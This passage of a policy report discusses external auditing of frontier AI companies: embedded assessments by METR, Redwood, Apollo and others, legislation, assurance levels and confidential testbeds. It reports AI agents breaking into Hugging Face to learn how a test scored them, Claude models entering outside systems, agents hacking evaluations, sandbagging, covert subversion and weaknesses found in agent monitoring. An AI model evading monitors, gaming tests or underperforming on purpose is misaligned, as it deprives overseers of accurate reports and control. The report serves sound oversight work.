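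Leicht's last reason is political. He thinks involving government officials in a private company's daily work is too intrusive, and compares the idea to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms. Private evaluators would put some distance between the government and the company. They could not give orders, so the government would have to make a separate decision each time it wanted to act on their reports.

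The shortage of skilled officials is a good reason to begin with private evaluators, but the shortage need not last. Britain's AISI has built a large technical team, so governments can acquire expertise if they pay for it. The rapport that Leicht values is also a risk, because evaluators who get on well with a company's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them. He recognises this and suggests rotating evaluators. He also concedes that the government would need some expertise of its own to oversee them.

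A law could give accredited private evaluators the same right of entry that bank examiners have, so their access would not have to depend on a company's consent. For now, Leicht would rely on the White House to call companies and tell them to let the evaluators in. That could work quickly, but it would depend on the interests of whoever made the call.

### The first assessments inside AI companies

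METR's audit at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unidentified weaknesses in both how much activity the monitors covered and how reliably they detected bad behaviour. METR said some of these would have been far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

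The results contributed to a broader review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that review, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, and planned to repeat the review periodically instead of waiting for a new release.

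METR and Redwood Research then tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept its devices in the building. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring and a possible one in the limits on OpenAI's coding agents. OpenAI later told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not checked the repairs. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring while they tested it.

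The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took place over the same summer. OpenAI first allowed the assessors two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from message boards that the agents had used. Three people could not read all of this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

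The investigators found that an important motive for the agents' behaviour was to understand how the test would score them. But they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the record of the agents' actions was unreliable in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the AI agents doing the analysis often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

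| Assessment | Assessors | Length | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | One from METR | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring system | No reported test of how staff handled alerts; only a tentative plan to return |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, July to August 2026 | One each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts on site; no check of the repairs |
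| Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research | Six days on site | Transcripts, message-board entries and answers to questions | No access to the main model or directly to infrastructure data; missing records |

These assessments show that outsiders can work inside an AI company and find problems its staff have missed. They are weaker evidence for stationing auditors there permanently, because nobody has yet tried it.

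### Seven decisions before the auditors arrive

Charnock and colleagues list seven things that a company and its auditors should agree on in advance. The first is what the auditors may examine. They recommend including at least three areas, all related to the company's own use of AI.

Auditors could examine how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They would check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, whether the monitors detect harmful behaviour and whether anyone reads the alerts in time to prevent harm. Anthropic has said that it has not extensively evaluated human review of alerts, so an auditor might usefully start there.

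Auditors would also examine the limits on what agents can do if monitoring fails. They would test the sandboxes and check whether each agent has only the tools, passwords and computing power its task requires. Anthropic, for example, has reported that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. An auditor could ask how the company chose which agents to sandbox, and whether any of the others do work dangerous enough to need it. Charnock and his co-authors know of no embedded assessment that has tried this kind of test.

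The remaining area is alignment, meaning whether a model follows its developer's intentions. Auditors could test checkpoints during training, check a random sample of training tasks for any that reward cheating, and watch for problems once the model is in use. They could also ask researchers whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. This work would require some of the most sensitive access, and auditors about as skilled as the company's senior researchers.

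Auditors inside a company can test systems directly, talk to staff and read documents, using each source to check the others. Suppose a company's policy says that someone reviews every serious alert within an hour. Auditors could look at the alert queue to see whether this happens and, if it does not, ask the staff on duty why. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, with a right to anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

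A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but may end just as the auditors find something worth investigating. A flexible visit lasts until the auditors have answered the agreed questions, though they and the company may disagree about when that is. A continuous presence costs the most but lets auditors follow a problem until the company has fixed it. The paper argues that AI is changing fast enough to justify a continuous presence now.

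If auditors are not there continuously, someone has to decide when they come. The loosest arrangement lets the company invite them when it likes, and it may choose times when it expects a good result. Regular visits prevent this but give the company time to tidy up beforehand. Visits after an important event, such as an accident or a big rise in a model's abilities, bring auditors in when they are most needed, as long as the company reports the event. Unannounced visits give the most realistic picture but are hard to arrange in an office where each visitor needs vetting and a secure computer. Charnock and colleagues suggest regular visits, with extra ones after important events, until continuous assessment is possible.

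The written terms cover access, security, the auditors' independence and their legal protection. Without these terms, a company could narrow the auditors' access once they started finding problems.

The last two decisions concern what the public learns and who must act on serious findings. The paper recommends a detailed public report at least every quarter. A senior employee at the company would be responsible for responding to the auditors' findings, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. If that failed, the problems would eventually go to a government agency.

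### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has designed its assessment at OpenAI around specific claims. It starts with a statement that would be reassuring if it were true and works out what evidence would test it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims, which concern "subversion", or covert work by a model against its developer's intentions:

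1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Evidence for the fourth claim makes evidence for the second and third more convincing, because a clean record in tests and internal use is less reassuring if a model can plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning. The first claim covers the cause of the problem, and Apollo can test it only with training records.

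Apollo will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, the behaviour its monitors have flagged and access to researchers. UA.News adds that Apollo will see relevant code and the results of training runs, including rewards and any available reasoning.

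A precise claim makes it easier to say what access an auditor needs, and harder for a company to offer only superficial access. Readers can also see exactly what the auditor did and did not assess. But a precise claim also narrows the audit. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, while much of the argument for embedding auditors is that they may notice things nobody expected. If Apollo's staff came across an unrelated danger, they might need OpenAI's permission to pursue it.

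### What the companies promised and what they have done

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was committing to host an external review team without waiting for others. The team would have "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

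Later that month, executives from both companies and from Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document with a looser promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported.

OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement says they will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms differ a good deal from one assessor to another.

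Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unflattering.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, training records and the results of OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that this review was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

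Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see its complete findings. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

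Goodfire will study the internals of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, so Goodfire is closer to a specialist contractor than an auditor. It will also publish some of what it learns.

These agreements do not provide what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Employees do not need approval to have a serious conversation with a colleague.

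OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but thinks the company has fallen short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House document and did not mention the stronger pledge. If the 2027 assessments are broader, the November terms will look like a reasonable trial.

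Anthropic has kept to the stronger wording. Six days after Amodei's pledge, it announced that evaluators from Accenture would have access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. But Anthropic also said that many details were unsettled, and that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI's agreements are narrower, but their terms are published, which makes their shortcomings easier to see.

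The arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators in the following weeks, and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that by October METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research in October. Both METR projects provide useful outside scrutiny, but neither is the permanent team that Amodei described.

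The companies' pledges don't give auditors a legal right of entry like the one nuclear inspectors have, so a company that finds the arrangement uncomfortable can offer less access next time.

### Trade secrets, legal exposure and staff time

The companies worry most about trade secrets. An embedded auditor may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product, or learn how the company's engineers solve a problem that has stumped its rivals. Documents can be kept in a secure room, but an auditor who later joined a competitor would take this knowledge along.

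Other industries have dealt with similar worries. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room and has read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts examine a company's source code on a secure computer, and the company records each inspection. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI companies, including company-owned devices, logs of what auditors look at and checks on any notes they take away. They also suggest a waiting period before an auditor can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With a strict enough rule, an auditor might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

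But some of these protections would weaken the audit. An auditor who is escorted everywhere and sits apart from the engineers will hear fewer of the unguarded remarks that make being on site valuable, and staff may be less candid in front of an escort. It would be better to let auditors see and hear a lot while strictly controlling what they can copy, take home or use in their next job. This would preserve more of the benefit of having them on site, though information could still leak.

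Legal exposure is harder to prevent. An auditor's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a US bank, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A company that invites auditors in may therefore create evidence against itself, a risk it would avoid by refusing. Auditors can promise to tell the company about any demand for their records, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The company can also check a draft report for factual errors and publish a reply.

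These steps help with secrets and mistakes, but they can't protect a company from an accurate finding that it misled the public. Charnock and his co-authors accept that developers will mostly have to bear this risk. It is unfair that companies that volunteer take on a risk that others can avoid by keeping auditors out, which is a good argument for making embedded audits compulsory.

Hosting auditors also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, who have to vet the visitors, set up their computers, answer their questions and sometimes stop a test from disrupting real work. Companies already do much of this for new employees, and standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the burden. That burden also looks smaller compared with the disruption from an accident. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in temporarily slowed its model development and brought "great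 cost and delays to frontier research".

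## The case for relying on third-party evaluators and testbeds

A government could rely on private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and the other assessors that OpenAI has let in, to test models from outside companies as well as inside them. The government would decide what an evaluation must cover and who is fit to run it, but would not do the testing itself. It could also help build testbeds for the evaluators.

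### What private evaluators offer

Leicht's point that private organisations already have the skilled people for embedded auditing also applies to outside testing. Besides AI evaluators such as METR, there are penetration-testing firms that break into computer systems at their owners' request, and accountants and lawyers who know how to inspect a company's records. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to bring all these skills together and adapt each time the technology changes. A private auditor can pay more than a ministry and can subcontract, hiring a biologist for one part of an audit and a hardware engineer for another.

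Having several evaluators can make mistakes easier to catch. If one state agency does all the testing, there may be no other results to compare with its own. Two evaluators who use different methods on the same model may disagree, which is a reason to look again. An auditor with several clients may also recognise a problem at one company because it has seen the same problem at another. Spreading the work limits the power of any single institution, too. Governments already regulate AI companies and make national security policy about AI, and Brundage and his co-authors would rather not give them the main responsibility for audits as well.

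The state would still have a large role. In financial auditing, private firms examine companies' accounts, while public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar division for AI and consider a purely private system inadequate. The National Law Review adds that a legal duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a regulation that prescribes how to build a model.

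Audits could be useful to customers as well. A hospital choosing a model could rely on a shared audit instead of running its own tests, and an insurer could use the findings to decide what to charge. Some insurers now refuse to cover any harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, has shown that manufacturers will pay for certification if buyers avoid products without it.

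But customers have little influence over a developer that has few of them. Brundage et al. give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize selling its models. Other companies may gain an advantage by cutting corners, at least for a while. The market had not produced deep audits by December 2025, when most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts that each company negotiated separately.

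### Endorsing audits, paying for them and accrediting auditors

The least a government can do is endorse audits that companies arrange for themselves. The Trump administration did this on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

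1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, looking for risks such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

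Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord has no legal force, and no agency supervises it. It also doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish their reports. A company could hire a friendly consultant, keep the findings private and still claim to have honoured the accord.

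The accord does give directors and investors a public promise they can cite, and the four layers could still be made law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, argues that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

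Grants and contracts give a government more influence than an endorsement does. It can pay evaluators to develop new tests or examine a particular model, and set conditions on their methods and independence. It can also use its position as a customer of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require an audit before buying AI services for sensitive work such as health care and defence. The contract would specify how deep the audit must go, which risks it must cover and what credentials the auditor needs. This could create steady demand for auditors without an industry-wide law, but it would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

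Accreditation helps buyers and officials tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. Brundage and his co-authors propose a scheme in which every accredited auditor would know the basics of AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. Further endorsements would cover specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. Academics and graduate students without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help the profession grow quickly.

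The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on the result and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods. A government could adopt these rules as conditions of accreditation, though accreditation alone would not oblige any company to hire an auditor.

### Legal duties to undergo an audit

The European Union comes close to imposing such an obligation. Its AI Act is binding, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) one way to comply. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

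Appendix 3.5 of the Code covers independent external evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 as requiring companies that sign the Code to have outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. These evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

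A company may skip the outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The first exemption avoids repeating tests on a model that has barely changed, but AISI's tests of Mythos Preview showed that a newer checkpoint can do things an earlier one could not. The second is fair to a company that can't find an evaluator, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty when demand for them is highest.

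Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall were due to begin a year later. By contrast, no regulator enforces the White House accord.

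Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet the law's definition, whichever is later. New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

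The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the developer choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published safety documents, but it can require them to read the material on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down.

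The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains any important departures from it, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the staff involved and any conflicts of interest.

Most of the duties the auditor checks concern a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and risks from internal use, but lets the developer set the thresholds. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The auditor also has no express duty to test a model. The audit should still catch a company that promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it.

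Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in penalties. Damage to its reputation may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

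### Should evaluators need a licence?

The federal proposal closest to the Illinois law adds a licensing system. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire "independent verification organisations", which the director of CAISI would license and oversee, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the draft called for audits twice a year.

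These organisations would judge whether a developer's framework was good enough, as well as whether the developer followed it. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes continuing assessments of whether the framework reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. These risks include hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. The assessments would close the main gap in the Illinois audit, but a private firm would have to make a judgement with large political consequences. Congress or CAISI would have to define an acceptable level of risk clearly enough for different firms to apply it consistently.

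Fathom, an organisation that supports the plan, likes that several licensed verifiers could compete and refine their methods while working to one public standard. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work.

The June draft also gave verifiers some protection against lawsuits. Without it, a small evaluator might refuse to audit the most dangerous models, because a developer with much more money could sue over a damaging report. But an auditor that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful, so Brundage and colleagues favour protecting only auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised good practice. They also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

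The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced its frontier-safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September the bill was waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped it would be held in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

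As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding new substantive duties on audits, which would put the Illinois approach under federal control. On 19 November, Trahan outlined changes that would keep stronger state laws, but a week later she had not published the text of a new bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her changes would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

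The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they may prefer to write a stronger bill next year.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. New evaluators could then start work without waiting for CAISI's approval, and an administration could not use licences to exclude evaluators it dislikes. But the government would lose the simplest way to remove a bad evaluator. A light licence with published criteria and a right of appeal would keep some benefits of both approaches.

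| Measure | Who may assess | What they examine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no set qualifications | The company's controls and monitoring | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators | The model's systemic risks | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor with demonstrated competence | Compliance with the Act and internal controls | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
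| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification organisations | Compliance and the adequacy of risk reduction | Bill in the House; revisions outlined in November |

### How much confidence an audit can give

Two companies could both truthfully claim to have passed an independent audit, even if one audit consisted of three weeks of tests on a single model and the other involved years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. At higher levels, the auditor checks more evidence directly and takes less on trust.

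The levels partly address ways a narrow audit can mislead. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier internal model. The tested version may be safe until someone adds a tool or relaxes a filter. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together, as when software connects a harmless-looking chatbot to other programs and lets it work for hours. Strong protection around the public product is little help if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded research server.

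**AAL-1, limited assurance**, covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of it, read its written reasoning, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words and switch off filters. The company also supplies an organisation chart, some internal information and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests, does some red-teaming and interviews key staff. An audit at this level can reveal a dangerous ability that standard methods bring out, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. But the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and is unlikely to discover anything the company has deliberately hidden. Brundage and his co-authors count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

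**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, covers the company as well as its systems. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, and records of past incidents and of how the company divided its computing power. The auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations to check the results, and looks for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the behaviour of the model it was given and the model the company sells, to check that the company hasn't supplied a safer one.

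At this level the auditor also compares release checklists and records of decisions with what staff say happened. This should expose careless work and selective reporting of favorable results. An auditor who examines only a sample can still miss problems elsewhere, including a training run that the company has kept secret.

**AAL-3, high assurance**, gives the auditor white-box access to every model and authority to examine any system or decision, in an audit that continues for years. Automated monitoring tracks changes to the models and accounts for the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as missing computing power. The auditor can also interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety in real time. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. Most attempts at concealment should fail, but the auditor still has to trust the monitoring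 equipment.

**AAL-4, very high assurance**, drops that assumption. Chips would produce cryptographic proof of what they were running, and auditors would take some apart to look for tampering. Several independent teams would inspect the company at short notice, and employees could earn a reward for reporting computing power the company had not declared. These measures resemble arms-control verification, and the paper suggests that a US-China agreement on AI safety might need them. Private auditors probably couldn't do this work without governments, because governments have the necessary legal authority and secret information.

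| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

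The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates for the upper levels were optimistic. METR's 2026 audits of agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI included some of the internal access that AAL-2 requires, but they were much shorter and narrower than an AAL-2 audit.

Legislators could use the levels to make audit requirements more precise. The Illinois law, for instance, could require AAL-2, which would oblige auditors to test models as well as read documents. It could also require auditors to state the level on the first page of the public report, so that readers don't mistake a short review of one product for a judgement on the whole company.

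### Testing without giving away the model

The higher levels require material that companies guard closely, and evaluators have private questions to protect. How well a testbed protects both sides depends partly on who runs it.

The simplest arrangement is to run the testbed on the developer's computers. The developer supplies the model and an interface, and the weights never leave those computers. But the developer may be able to record the questions, as AISI fears. Evaluators can partly check whether the developer trains on them by including a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, among the questions. If a later model can reproduce the canary, the developer has probably trained it on the test.

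A cloud company or another outside host could instead run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Suppose a government laboratory wants to put confidential questions about biological weapons to an unreleased model. The laboratory and the developer first inspect the program that will ask the questions and score the answers. The laboratory then sends its questions to the enclave and the developer sends its model, both encrypted.

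Before either side releases the key to its material, the processor produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. If the record matches the program both sides approved, they release their keys and the test begins. Afterwards, the enclave outputs only the result they agreed on, which may be a single score. The tester can't read the model's weights, even if an encrypted copy has left the company, and the developer can't read the test questions.

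OpenMined used enclaves of this kind, running on Nvidia H100 chips, in small-scale work with Anthropic and AISI. CAISI has also worked with OpenMined on confidential evaluation. The method would suit private tests such as PortBench.

Enclaves work best for tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring. A red-teamer needs to read each answer before deciding what to try next, and a specialist may need to read the full answer to judge whether it is dangerous. An evaluator who sees only a score of 40% can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or underperformed on purpose. The two sides could let a few approved testers read complete transcripts in a secure room and take away only notes that have been checked for secrets. This would improve the evaluation, but more people would see sensitive material.

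Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", which read confidential documents from both firms but take no part in business decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. An AI evaluator could divide its staff the same way, so that people who saw one developer's methods would not advise another.

Government laboratories could also host testbeds. The TEST AI Act, which senators first introduced in 2023, would direct NIST and the Department of Energy to set up testbeds for trustworthy AI. The department's national laboratories have supercomputers and staff with security clearances, which most private evaluators lack. Under a stricter proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal, high-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release, Broadband Breakfast reported. A copy of the model would probably have to leave the company, unless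 the developer could install its own locked hardware at the facility.

Regulators already run test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions. A public testbed for AI could be especially useful to university researchers and small evaluators, who may know how to design a good test but can't afford the computers or the security that a developer would demand. It would let more organisations do serious evaluations. The host would need to keep the test conditions close to those in which people use the model.

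### An auditor of auditors

One objection to private audits is that a market for them may reward leniency. A developer that can choose its auditor may avoid one known for harsh reports, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to soften its findings. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors can still hope for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what can happen when financial auditors depend on a few large clients.

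After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work. Brundage and his co-authors propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would accredit auditors, track the quality of their work, and punish serious violations with fines or loss of accreditation. As a private body with public powers, it could pay its staff more than the civil service does, but a government would have final approval of its standards.

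To catch a lenient auditor, the body could give a second team the same access and have it repeat the audit. It could also show several auditors the same evidence and measure how often they agree. An auditor that regularly found fewer problems than the others would have to explain why. If accreditation were necessary for legally required audits, losing it could cost an auditor all of that business, which should outweigh the benefit of pleasing one client.

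The oversight body could come under pressure as well. The proposal would give many board seats to people from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession. The body would get money from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members. These measures should make it harder for any one company or government to control the body, but governments that disagree about AI might also disagree about whom to appoint.

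Even a well-run oversight body can encourage auditors to follow a checklist instead of looking for danger. Its standards could reduce this risk by stating what an audit must achieve and leaving the methods open, since model capabilities and attacks change within months. Inspectors would then have to judge the quality of the work, which takes some of the scarce expertise that led the government to rely on private auditors. The body would still need fewer experts than a full state testing programme, because it could repeat a sample of audits instead of carrying out all of them.

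The record in financial auditing is mixed. Conflicts of interest have persisted since the reforms that created the PCAOB, so an equivalent body for AI would probably reduce auditors' leniency without ending it. There are also few qualified AI auditors. If only four or five organisations can do the work, withdrawing accreditation from one could leave developers unable to meet a legal deadline, so the threat to do so would be hard to believe. Smaller penalties would be more credible at first. The oversight body could fine an auditor, publish its criticisms of a particular report, or let the auditor work only under another organisation's lead for a year or two.

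Creating such a body would take time and new laws. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of audits in the meantime and publish the results at least every quarter. The reviewers could check whether a report gives enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the work, though they could not punish anyone. Developers and their customers would then have some evidence about which auditors to trust before a regulator could provide it.

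## What can be found from outside a company

Even a strict auditor can judge only what it gets to see, so the choice among the three options depends on whether a tester who has the model, but no access to the company's systems and staff, can find the most important dangers. Such a tester can find some of them. The evidence for others is in training records, agents' permissions and monitoring software, and no amount of questioning the finished model will reveal it.

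### Dangers in the model and dangers in the company

An outside tester uses a model through much the same interface as a criminal seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so the test can closely resemble real misuse. The tester may not need the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the companies had no involvement.

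Outside tests can show that a model has an ability much more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model takes over a simulated company network, it has that ability, whatever its developer claims. Testers still have to read the transcripts, because some apparent successes are cheats. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions agents that seemed to have finished long tasks but had hacked the evaluation. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more computing power or no refusal training.

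METR also wants the public to have better evidence on three questions about work inside the companies. The first is what internal incidents show about a model's alignment, and whether training may be hiding signs of something worse. The second is whether a company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much faster the company's own capabilities are growing because of AI.

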